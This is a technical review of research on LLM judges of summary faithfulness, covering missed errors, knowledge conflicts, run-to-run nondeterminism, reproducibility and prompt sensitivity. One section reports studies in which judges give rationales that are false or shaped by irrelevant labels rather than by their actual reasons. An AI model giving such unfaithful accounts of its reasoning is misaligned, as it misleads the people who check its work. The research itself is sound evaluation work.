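Newer judges have higher scores, but on easier material. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SummEval, counting a summary as faithful only if all three experts had given it a 5 for consistency. GPT-5 Mini was right on 88.7% of the summaries and Gemini on 86.9%. But 81.6% of the summaries are faithful by that rule, so a judge that passed every summary would score only a few points lower. Their results on QAGS-C are more informative because about half of its 235 news summaries are unfaithful. GPT-5 Mini was right on 86.0% of the set and Gemini on 87.7%.

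Some of the remaining disagreement came from faulty human labels. Two of the researchers reviewed 141 summaries on which the two judges and the original label did not all agree. When both judges had flagged a summary that the label called faithful, the reviewers agreed with the judges in 43 of 44 cases. When both judges had passed a summary that the label called unfaithful, the reviewers agreed with them in only 27 of 40. GPT-5 Mini alone passed the summary in 19 cases, and the reviewers found it wrong in 18 of them. *FaithLens* (2025) cites a finding that two other benchmarks also had labelling problems, with 9.1% of examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled.

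The reviewers upheld these judges' findings of error much more often than their findings of no error. However, the reviewers were not independent, because they read the judges' reasons before deciding, and the two judges' verdicts counted as votes when the reviewers could not agree. They also never saw errors that both judges and the original annotators had missed.

The closest evidence for mid-2026 models comes from data-to-text generation, in which a model turns a short list of facts into sentences. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' grades for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, with human grades. On 108 outputs not used to tune the prompt, Claude Opus 5 gave the same grade as the human annotator 70% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48%. The outputs were in four languages, including the rarely written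 Upper Sorbian, which made the task harder. But each input had only one to nine facts, and checking a summary against a whole article requires more searching.

The articles in these tests are short, averaging under 400 words in SummEval and QAGS-C. A judge checking a summary of a hundred-page report first has to find the relevant passage, and high accuracy on short news articles is little evidence that it can.

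### Which errors judges miss

Some errors are much easier to overlook than others. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TOFUEVAL*, had professional linguists check 1,479 summaries of interviews and council meetings, sentence by sentence, and explain what was wrong with each unfaithful sentence. They sorted the errors into seven types:

- Information from outside the source: a summary claimed that President Obama had called for procurement reform, which the source does not mention.
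- A fact attached to the wrong thing: a summary described the current fleet as over budget, when the source was talking about its planned replacement.
- Opinion as fact: a summary stated outright that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves, which was one guest's view.
- A wrong inference: job cuts of 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 at three carmakers became a total of 300,000.
- The wrong tense or degree of certainty: a ruling that could allow students to graduate became one that had allowed it.
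- Contradiction: a summary had experts disagreeing with the airlines that weather was beyond their control, when the experts did not disagree.
- A small shift in meaning: a trial that was about to resume was, in the summary, about to begin.

The judges in this study date from 2023. In summaries about the main topic of an interview, GPT-4, the best of them, flagged only 1.4% of the faithful sentences but missed 68.8% of the unfaithful ones. AlignScore, a far smaller model trained to detect unsupported text, missed 37.9% of the unfaithful sentences but also flagged 23.9% of the faithful ones.

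GPT-4 did better when the summary was about a topic that the source barely touched on, missing 33.9% of the unfaithful sentences for interviews and 12.6% for council meetings. The summarizing models had filled such summaries with outside information, the only type of error that all the better detectors caught fairly often. A name or event that appears nowhere in the source is easy to notice. Attaching the right words to the wrong fleet is harder to notice because every word is in the source, and the judge has to work out how they fit together.

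Current models may no longer make many of these particular errors, but models newer than GPT-4 still tend to be too lenient. Even with the annotations, o3-mini missed a larger share of unfaithful summaries than the share of consistent summaries it wrongly flagged. In nearly all the cases where GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed, it had missed an error.

### Correct verdicts with false reasons

People who check a judge's work often read its explanation, so a false explanation can mislead them even when the verdict is right. For each of six judges, Tang and colleagues took 20 sentences that both the judge and the linguists had called unfaithful, and compared the judge's explanations with the linguists'. GPT-4's explanations were correct for 80% of the sentences, and the other judges' were correct for 40% to 60%.

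In four of 20 cases, GPT-4 caught a real error but misdescribed it. With so few cases, its true rate of correct explanations could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and the result is weak evidence about today's models. The comparison seems fair, because when two linguists both found a sentence unfaithful, they gave equivalent explanations more than 95% of the time. A judge was therefore unlikely to lose marks for noticing a different but genuine error.

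Medical summaries provide clear examples of judges crediting a summary with information that appears only in the source text. For *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 345 plain-language summaries of clinical trials and had two senior medical students grade how well each described the patients, the treatment, what the treatment was compared with, and the outcomes. They then gave the same task to language models.

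According to the human expert, one summary did not clearly mention the patients. Mistral 7B still judged its description of them accurate and listed details that came from the trial's abstract, including 16 eyes of 16 patients and the causes of their eye disease. Another summary never mentioned the placebo, but Llama 2 praised it for doing so accurately. The abstract and the summary were in the same prompt and discussed the same trial, and these small models apparently confused the two texts.

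GPT-4 mostly avoided this mistake but was too lenient. It correctly identified that one summary left out that the patients were adults and what kind of hospital treated them, but called the omission unimportant. Llama 2 was sometimes too strict. It criticized a summary for not giving gender, race or socioeconomic status, although the expert was satisfied with "200 adults". Joseph and colleagues examined only a small sample of rationales and did not count these faults, so the examples don't show how often they occur.

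A judge can also give a rationale that justifies its preference but isn't the reason for it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for this by having judges compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older extractive program. The judges saw each pair without labels, with correct author labels, with those labels swapped, and with official-looking badges that carried no information. Since the summaries stayed the same, any consistent shift in the explanation must come from the labels.

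Tapwal and colleagues found that swapped labels and empty badges substantially shifted judges' rationales even where the verdict did not change. A judge might prefer the same summary each time, but praise its fluency when the label names a language model and its closeness to the source when the label names an extractive program. The test shows that a rationale is poor evidence of what determined the verdict, but it does not measure how many rationales are false, since both comments could be true. Conversely, a judge can write sound rationales and still give every summary the same score.

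### When the source contradicts what the model knows

Facts that a language model learns in training can override the text in its prompt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this for question answering in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave the judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked only whether the candidate was correct according to the reference.

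The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For a question asking who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an actor. A candidate that named Bing Russell now matched the reference, so the judge should have accepted it. Instead, the judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, and rejected the candidate.

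For each question, the researchers paired each reference with each candidate. Accuracy under a given reference is the average of how often the judge accepts the matching candidate and how often it rejects the other. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 97.6% with the original references and 64.2% with random replacements of the same kind, such as one person for another. With the replacements, it accepted only 54.3% of the candidates that matched the new reference and rejected 74.1% of those that gave the original answer. On science questions, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2%, which is worse than guessing.

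All thirteen judges lost accuracy under random replacement, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 fell only from 98.4% to 95.7% on NQ-Open. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.5% to 69.7%, while its version that reasons before answering fell from 98.7% to 91.5%. Size alone did not help, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

To test whether the odd task had confused the judges, Lee and colleagues used each judge's own wrong answers as the new references. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions as long as the reference agreed with what they had learned. The loss was greater when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model's knowledge is presumably weaker.

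Better instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on NQ-Open from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3, because the extra reasoning gave it more chances to contradict the reference. But when the replacements were plausible, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 13.0 points to 8.1.

Lee and colleagues did not test summaries, and their random replacements are far stranger than anything in a normal article. Plausible replacements are a better comparison, and with those Llama-3.3-70B lost only 3.5 points on NQ-Open. An article also gives a judge much more context than a one-line reference does. But many sources contradict a model's training data, including news published after training, corrections to well-known figures, and fiction.

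If an article names a country's new prime minister but the judge's training data predates the change, the judge may flag a summary that correctly names the new prime minister and pass one that names the old. The second mistake is especially likely to go unnoticed if the summarizing model has the same outdated knowledge. Kochelka and colleagues saw Llama 4 Scout replace source information with outside knowledge in this way. When told to use only data that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it wrote the true date, 1620.

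Their results suggest that the effect on a strong current judge is small. They had judges grade text written from true facts, from facts with real names swapped, and from facts about invented people and places. On the five-point scale, Kimi K3 graded text based on true facts 0.35 points higher than humans did and text based on swapped facts 0.16 points higher, a difference of about a fifth of a point.

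Even a small bias of this kind can distort a comparison. Kimi graded models as only 0.05 points less faithful to the swapped facts than to the true ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's grades of the same text showed a difference of 0.18. A researcher who relied on DeepSeek would have greatly overestimated how strongly the writing models resist false input. With a small or older judge, it is worth checking some summaries of sources that contradict common knowledge before trusting its verdicts on them.

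### What the remedies gain

Giving the judge less text to check at a time can reduce missed errors. Tang and colleagues compared judging a whole summary at once with judging each sentence separately and failing the summary if any sentence failed. Tamber and colleagues went further and had a language model split sentences into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

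| Unit checked | Judge | Material | Whole summary at once | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | GPT-4 | Interviews, main topics | 58.2% | 63.7% |
| Sentence | GPT-4 | Council meetings, main topics | 56.6% | 74.7% |
| Sentence | GPT-3.5 | Interviews, minor topics | 71.2% | 65.8% |
| Claim | GPT-4o | Average of four datasets | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of four datasets | 58.6% | 67.8% |

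Checking summaries sentence by sentence improved GPT-4's results on all four parts of the test, by 3 to 18 points. It helped GPT-3.5 on three parts and hurt it on the fourth. Splitting summaries into claims helped the small Llama model considerably, but GPT-4o and o3-mini did better when they judged the whole summary at once. The comparison for claims doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the prompts also differed and the table shows the better of two prompts for whole summaries.

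When a judge checks each sentence separately and fails a summary if any sentence is flagged, longer summaries are more likely to be failed wrongly. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of faithful sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly fail 40% of faithful ten-sentence summaries (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). This was less of a problem for GPT-4 in 2023 because it raised so few false alarms. A judge that flags more readily may need a second check on each sentence it rejects.

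Asking the judge to explain its verdicts does little for accuracy. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 add an explanation to each verdict, its balanced accuracy changed by about a point at most. Requiring quotations also had little overall effect in a test by Joseph and colleagues, who had GPT-4 first copy out the passages about patients, treatments and results, then grade the summary from those passages alone. The Spearman correlation between its average grades and the experts' rose only from 0.619 to 0.633. The correlation rose more for grades on what the treatment was compared with (0.558 to 0.649), but it fell for grades on the trial's results (0.667 to 0.604).

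Tapwal and colleagues use quotations to stop a judge from adjusting its reasons to fit its preference. In their method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary with quotations from the source. It cannot change the notes afterwards and must base its scores, then its ranking, on them alone. This made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to irrelevant labels. It may not make them more accurate, since a judge can quote the wrong passage and base its verdict on it.

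A simple program can also check quotations. Atasoy and colleagues asked for the exact words of the summary that the source did not support. If those words do not occur in the summary, the judge has made them up or taken them from the source, and the program can reject the verdict without a human reader. The same check would have caught Mistral's 16 patients if the judge had been required to quote the summary's description of them. It cannot detect missed errors, because the judge provides no quotation for an error it does not report.

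## Repeating the same judgement

A judge that misses an error in a summary may catch it when given exactly the same prompt again. Unless researchers know how much its scores vary when the prompt and model stay the same, they cannot tell whether a new prompt or model has changed them.

### Why identical calls give different answers

The most familiar cause is sampling, in which the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. It calculates these from numbers called logits, one for every possible token:

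p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. If a judge can only answer "yes" or "no", with logits of 2 and 1, it answers "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At 0 the software takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling, so the answer should always be "yes".

Hidden reasoning adds more randomness. Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and two runs can diverge at any token in it. One run may check the dates in the summary against the source while another does not. Users cannot always turn off this randomness. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, note that OpenAI's interface has no temperature setting for GPT-5-mini. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from the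 same company, still samples during its reasoning when the temperature is 0.

Even without sampling, the logits can vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) argue in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the order varies mainly because batch sizes change, and not, as many people assume, because a graphics chip's parallel calculations finish unpredictably. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change how the software groups its sums, and therefore how it rounds them.

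The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. But a long rationale has many places where a near tie can occur, and one different word can change the rest of the text. He and Thinking Machines Lab also released code meant to make the results independent of batch size. People who run a judge on their own machines can use it, but customers of a hosted model depend on what the provider uses.

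*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists further possible causes but does not test them. Providers spread requests over different generations of hardware. Some models pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and other users' requests in the same batch can affect which experts the model uses.

Several companies may host the same open model, and they often compress it by storing each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. A service that forwards requests to whichever host is available can therefore send two identical prompts to slightly different versions of the model. For this reason, Zarei and colleagues used a single host for their repeated calls to DeepSeek-V3.1.

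### How often verdicts on summaries change

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured self-agreement on SummaC, a collection of six datasets in which people labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source. They ran each judge three times at a temperature of 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B.

If a judge uses both labels equally often, these alphas mean that two runs disagree on about 34%, 19% and 11% of the summaries; if one label is much more common, they mean fewer disagreements. Adding worked examples to the prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, changed alpha by less than 0.02. The instructions may have contributed to the disagreement, since missing key points counted as an inconsistency. Every summary leaves something out, so the judge had to decide each time whether the omissions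 were serious enough to count.

Self-agreement also depends on the criterion. On SummEval, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the DeepSeek and Qwen judges gave quite consistent ratings for coherence and consistency, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency.

An earlier result for GPT-4 was less favourable. Stureborg and colleagues found an alpha of 0.587 between repeated samples of its scores on SummEval, compared with 0.659 between the human experts. One would expect a judge to agree with itself more than different people agree with each other. The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-4, because the experts had revised some of their scores after seeing one another's.

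The best recent evidence on summaries comes from Zarei and colleagues, who had four judges compare summaries of 50 science articles from *The Guardian* and sent every prompt three times. All the summaries of an article were about the same length and many were close in quality, so the comparisons were difficult. Each of the three passes produced 600 verdicts per judge and prompt. The table shows how many verdicts differed, on average, between two passes.

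| Judge | Reasoning model | Judge must pick a winner | Judge may answer "Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 12.8% | 11.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 14.9% | 12.0% |

The last column includes only comparisons where both passes picked a winner, so it leaves out changes to or from "Equal". The two reasoning models were much less consistent, even though GPT-5-mini ran at its lowest reasoning effort. This fits the explanation that hidden reasoning adds randomness but does not establish it, because the four models also differ in many other ways.

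Statistics calculated from many verdicts were steadier than the verdicts themselves. Zarei and colleagues also counted how often a judge chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. Between passes, this rate varied by at most 3.3 percentage points for the non-reasoning models and 5.7 for the reasoning models. A single run can still give a misleading rate. In their original experiment, GPT-OSS-120b had a rate of 13.0% on these 50 articles when it could answer "Equal", but the three repeats gave 17.7% to 20.7%. The rate on all 200 articles in that experiment was 18.1%, so the 13.0% was probably due to chance.

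### Evidence from other tasks

Two larger studies of repetition tested chatbots on general questions instead of summaries. Their percentages do not apply directly to summaries, but both studies found that changes were concentrated in a minority of cases.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. The average flip rate was 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the questions never produced a different verdict. But each judge had a flip rate above 20% for eight of the 29 questions, and the highest was 56%. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which makes flips more likely. The order of the answers also varied at random between repeats, so the order may have caused some of the flips.

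At a temperature of 0, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari found a similar range with newer models, also at temperature 0. Each judge made several thousand comparisons, ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. The highest rate was 9.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another set. These rates may be underestimates, because Ayyagari did not stop providers from storing an answer and returning it again.

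The two studies define "flip rate" differently. Yagubyan measures the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, while Ayyagari measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a judge prefers the first answer in 90% of runs, its flip rate is 10% by Yagubyan's definition and 18% by Ayyagari's (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Yagubyan's 13.6% therefore understates how often two runs of the same comparison would disagree.

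The instability is also uneven, which an average doesn't show. Gemini gave the same verdict in every run on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Much of this disagreement cancelled out in the rankings of the ten models that had written the answers, and Gemini put the same five models at the top in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less steady, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

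None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The low rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that a hosted model can be almost perfectly repeatable, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far less consistent on the same platform. Anyone using a new judge would need to measure its consistency on their own summaries.

### Majority votes and switching sampling off

The usual remedies for unstable verdicts are running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict, or switching sampling off. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried both on SummaC and compared the results with the human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

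| Judge | Single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Majority voting over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the vote was more accurate than the best of the three runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling makes a judge less accurate, but the evidence is weak because none of the drops is larger than one standard deviation of the sampled runs. A judge without sampling seems to be about as accurate as any single sampled run, and it needs one run instead of three.

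Voting helps when the judge is usually right about a summary. If each run is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three runs is correct with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judgement is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is correct with probability 0.90 when p = 0.8, but only 0.35 when p = 0.4. The vote therefore corrects occasional errors but makes the judge less accurate on summaries it usually gets wrong. The overall gain on SummaC suggests that the first effect was stronger there.

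If a judge reasons before it answers, running it at temperature 0 can produce a different verdict from a majority vote over many sampled answers. At temperature 0, the model takes the most likely token at each step and follows a single line of reasoning. Many other lines of reasoning, each less likely, may lead to the opposite verdict and together win the vote. If the judge immediately answers "yes" or "no", the two methods should agree, because the most likely token is also the most common answer.

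Yagubyan estimated how many votes it takes to reach a stable verdict. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The majority of three votes matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of eleven 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the 50-run majority incorrect, but the study had no human labels for these questions. The estimates therefore show how quickly votes converge on the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong.

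For scores, the equivalent of voting is averaging. If one score has reliability r, the average of k scores has reliability

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini's repeated scores on a ten-point scale had a reliability of 0.58. Averaging five scores would raise the reliability to about 0.87, and would raise the judge's highest possible correlation with perfect labels from 0.76 to 0.93.

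In practice, averaging repeated scores may not raise the correlation at all. Stureborg and colleagues compared single GPT-4 scores at temperature 0 with averages of ten scores at temperature 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, averaging raised Kendall's tau with the SummEval experts' ratings from 0.339 to 0.397, probably in part because averages produce fewer ties. On a scale from 1 to 10, it lowered tau from 0.428 to 0.389. The higher temperature may have caused some of this drop, so the test does not isolate the effect of averaging.

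### Noise shrinks with repetition, bias does not

If a judge's systematic error (bias) on a summary is b, its random error (noise) has a standard deviation of σ and the runs are independent, the typical error of an average of k scores is

√(b² + σ²/k)

In Yagubyan's data, σ was about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. If a judge with that σ also scores a summary half a point too high on average, its typical error is 0.78 points for one run and 0.53 for the average of ten, and averaging more runs would not bring it below 0.5.

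Majority votes on faithfulness have the same limitation. If runs are independent, a judge that catches a certain kind of error only 10% of the time would catch it just 3% of the time by a majority vote of three runs. Failing the summary if any of the three runs flags an error would raise this to 27%, but it would also produce more false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of faithful summaries in one run would wrongly flag 14% under that rule, again assuming independent runs. A majority vote would be the wrong choice for someone screening summaries for dangerous errors, who may accept more false alarms in order to catch more of those errors.

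Repeated runs can still help direct human effort. If a judge gives a summary three different grades in three runs, the grade is uncertain, and a person can check that summary first.

When the aim is to rank summarization systems, more articles are usually a better investment than more repeats. The standard error of a system's average score, over n articles with k runs each, is

√(σ_a²/n + σ_r²/(nk))

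where σ_a is the variation between articles and σ_r the variation between runs. With σ_a = 1 and σ_r = 0.6, scoring 100 articles once gives a standard error of 0.117. Scoring the same articles ten times lowers it only to 0.102, while spending the same 1,000 calls on 1,000 different articles lowers it to 0.037.

Ayyagari also found that most of the uncertainty in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking of ten models came from the limited number of user requests. Six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate statistically, and there were still six after removing the variation between runs from the calculation.

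### Repeating a study months later

All the studies above repeated their calls within a single project. Someone repeating a published evaluation a year later may find that the judge model is no longer available. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but Google withdrew the older one from its cloud platform during the study.

Open models are safer because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run them. Yet most researchers use a hosting company, and hosts also drop models. Zarei and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 in their main experiment, but their host later restricted it to customers who paid for a dedicated deployment, so they had to run their three repeats on another host's copy. The move seems to have done little harm. On the same 50 articles, with no "Equal" option, the judge chose the same position when the order was swapped in 33.0% of pairs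 on the original host and in 31.0% to 32.7% on the new one.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Providers often offer a model under a dated name, which refers to one fixed snapshot, and under a shorter alias, which they can later point to new weights. Ayyagari used aliases in the main experiment but checked that the version reported by the server stayed constant. Without this check, a researcher who repeats the calls later cannot tell ordinary noise from a change of model, which can shift all the scores at once.

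Human evaluations are not necessarily easier to repeat. In the ReproNLP project, research teams repeat published human evaluations as exactly as they can. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, took three evaluations that one repeat had confirmed and another had contradicted. The texts evaluated were explanations of fact-checks in one case, summaries of meetings in another and summaries of basketball games in the third. They gave the same tasks to twelve panels of language models and averaged the scores over three runs.

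The panels' scores agreed with the original study and the repeat that had confirmed it. For the meeting summaries, the panels' average scores for each system correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the original human scores, but close to zero with those from the contradictory repeat. Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error in that repeat had separated the scores from their summaries. They propose using judges to check which of two conflicting human evaluations is more plausible.

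These correlations are less impressive than they look. The fact-checking case compares only three systems. The meeting case compares six systems and a set of human-written summaries, which both the original raters and the panels scored far higher than the systems' summaries. Without the human-written summaries, the correlations calculated from the published averages fall to between 0.21 and 0.57. The panels recognised the human-written summaries as better, which did not happen in the contradictory repeat, but were much less reliable at ranking the systems.

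The study also gives an example of how missing records can prevent an exact repetition. The individual ratings from the original fact-checking study still exist, but the script that turned them into system scores does not. Two teams rewrote the script and got different scores from the same ratings, and Huidrom and Belz's version gave slightly different results again.

### What to record

A published evaluation should contain enough detail for someone else to rerun it, and enough data to be useful if the judge has disappeared:

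- **The model.** This means the full dated name, the version that the server reported, the host, the numerical precision and the dates of the calls.
- **All settings, including defaults.** Zarei and colleagues had not specified a reasoning effort for GPT-OSS-120b and had to run extra tests to work out that the host's default was "medium". The setting matters. On identical pairs, the judge answered "Equal" 12.7% of the time at low effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high.
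- **The complete prompt.** It should include any system message and show where the article and the summaries appeared.
- **How a program read the verdicts, and how often it failed.** In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini's answers contained no readable verdict, mostly because they hit the length limit first. Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format almost eliminated the problem. A study that silently dropped such answers would be hard to reproduce.
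- **The number of runs and how often they disagreed.** Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, and Yagubyan at least ten. Fewer can be enough to estimate the overall rate. With 500 different summaries, two runs would measure a disagreement rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. Further runs mainly help to identify which summaries are unstable.
- **The texts, the raw answers and the scoring script.** Zarei and colleagues released their prompts, code and verdicts, but withheld the articles and summaries, partly because of *The Guardian*'s licence. Other researchers can therefore recalculate the results, but they cannot send the same summaries to another judge.

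## Changing the wording, the rating scale or the criteria in the prompt

A published prompt lets other people repeat an evaluation exactly, but the team that wrote it will probably keep editing it. They might correct a typo, change "assess" to "rate", or replace a five-point scale with a ten-point one. Any of these edits can change the scores, which is a fault in the judge only if the edit left the question unchanged.

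A surface change to the prompt, such as a typo, an extra line break or a synonym, doesn't change the task. A human grader would ignore it, so a judge whose scores change is unreliable. A design change gives the judge a different task, such as grading on another scale or under another definition. For example, if a team adds to its definition of relevance that a summary must include the main figures, scores for summaries without them should fall. If those scores stay the same, the judge isn't applying the new definition.

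It can be hard to tell whether an edit changes only the wording of a prompt or also its criteria. For example, if a summary adds a true fact that is not in the article, a judge can correctly answer yes to "Is the summary accurate?" and no to "Does the article support the summary?" Anyone who tests a judge with paraphrased prompts therefore has to check that the paraphrases mean the same thing, ideally by asking people who do not know how the judge answered.

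### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges on SummEval with the G-Eval prompt and three altered copies of it. One copy had typos in five words, another had three extra line breaks, and the third had five verbs or adjectives replaced with synonyms. The researchers chose the words for the typos by their attention weights in a small language model, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each word.

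They deliberately kept the changes small. In their view, rewriting whole sentences or reordering the grading instructions creates a new measuring instrument that needs its own test, partly because such changes are known to alter models' answers substantially. But if a change creates a new instrument because it alters the answers, a judge can hardly fail a test of prompt sensitivity. A better criterion is whether the change would lead a careful human grader to give different scores.

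To analyse the scores, Choi and colleagues used the graded response model, which comes from educational testing. It separates how able the students are from how hard the exam questions are. Here the summaries take the place of the students, and the four versions of the prompt take the place of the questions. The probability that summary j gets a score of at least k under prompt p is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p (θ_j − β_pk)))

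- θ_j is the quality of the summary, which is the same for all four prompts. The model infers it from the judge's own scores, so it means quality as this judge sees it.
- β_pk is the threshold for score k. A summary whose quality is exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of scoring k or more.
- α_p is how sharply the prompt separates summaries just above a threshold from those just below it.

Suppose α is 2, the threshold for a 4 is 0 and the threshold for a 5 is 1. A summary with a quality of 0.5 then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4 and a 27% chance of scoring 5. If a typo in the prompt raised the threshold for a 4 to 0.5, the same summary's chance of scoring at least 4 would fall to 50%.

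Choi and colleagues then measured prompt consistency. For each prompt, they grouped the summaries by the score they received and calculated how much θ varied within each group:

V_p = Σ (variance of θ among summaries with score k) / (K_p − 1), summed over the K_p different scores that the judge used

C_V = standard deviation of V_p across the four prompts / mean of V_p

C_V is close to 0 if the judge sorts the summaries equally cleanly under every prompt. Choi and colleagues accept values below 0.1, a convention from fields such as analytical chemistry. A C_V of 0.1 means that V_p typically varied by 10% of its mean, not that 10% of the scores changed.

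Their other measure is marginal reliability:

ρ = variance of the estimated qualities / (variance of the estimated qualities + average squared uncertainty of the estimates)

Choi and colleagues set the minimum acceptable ρ at 0.7, at which 70% of the variation reflects differences between summaries and 30% is uncertainty. They interpret a high C_V with an acceptable ρ as sensitivity to the prompt, and a low ρ as a more basic weakness of the judge.

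The table shows C_V, then ρ, for each judge and criterion.

| Judge | Relevance | Consistency | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.21 / 0.89 | 0.09 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 / 0.92 | 0.05 / 0.91 | 0.06 / 0.90 | 0.29 / 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.89 | 0.06 / 0.92 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.17 / 0.86 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.22 / 0.87 |
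| Qwen3-235B | 0.09 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.66 | 0.09 / 0.91 | 0.16 / 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.36 / 0.83 | 0.25 / 0.63 | 0.13 / 0.81 | 0.18 / 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.17 / 0.92 | 0.07 / 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.92 | 0.15 / 0.88 |

Only nine of the 28 combinations meet both thresholds, and no judge meets them on all four criteria. Summarization was still the most stable task in the study. When the judges rated generated images, C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

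Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the prompt when judging text. The results for the two Qwen models support this on all four criteria. GPT-4o was far less sensitive than GPT-4o-mini on consistency and fluency, but much more sensitive on coherence (0.29 for GPT-4o, 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini).

All four values of ρ below 0.7 are for consistency. The study's text gives a range of 0.81 to 0.94 for SummEval, which does not match these results. The low values may reflect the summaries more than the judges. If a judge gives nearly all of SummEval's mostly faithful summaries a 5 for consistency, the scores show only that their quality is above the model's top threshold, so the model's estimates remain uncertain.

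The C_V results are less precise than the threshold implies, because each one comes from only four prompts. If a judge's true C_V were 0.10 and V_p followed a normal distribution, the estimate would fall between about 0.03 and 0.18 in 95% of tests. Twenty of the 28 results are in that range, so it matters little whether they are above or below 0.1.

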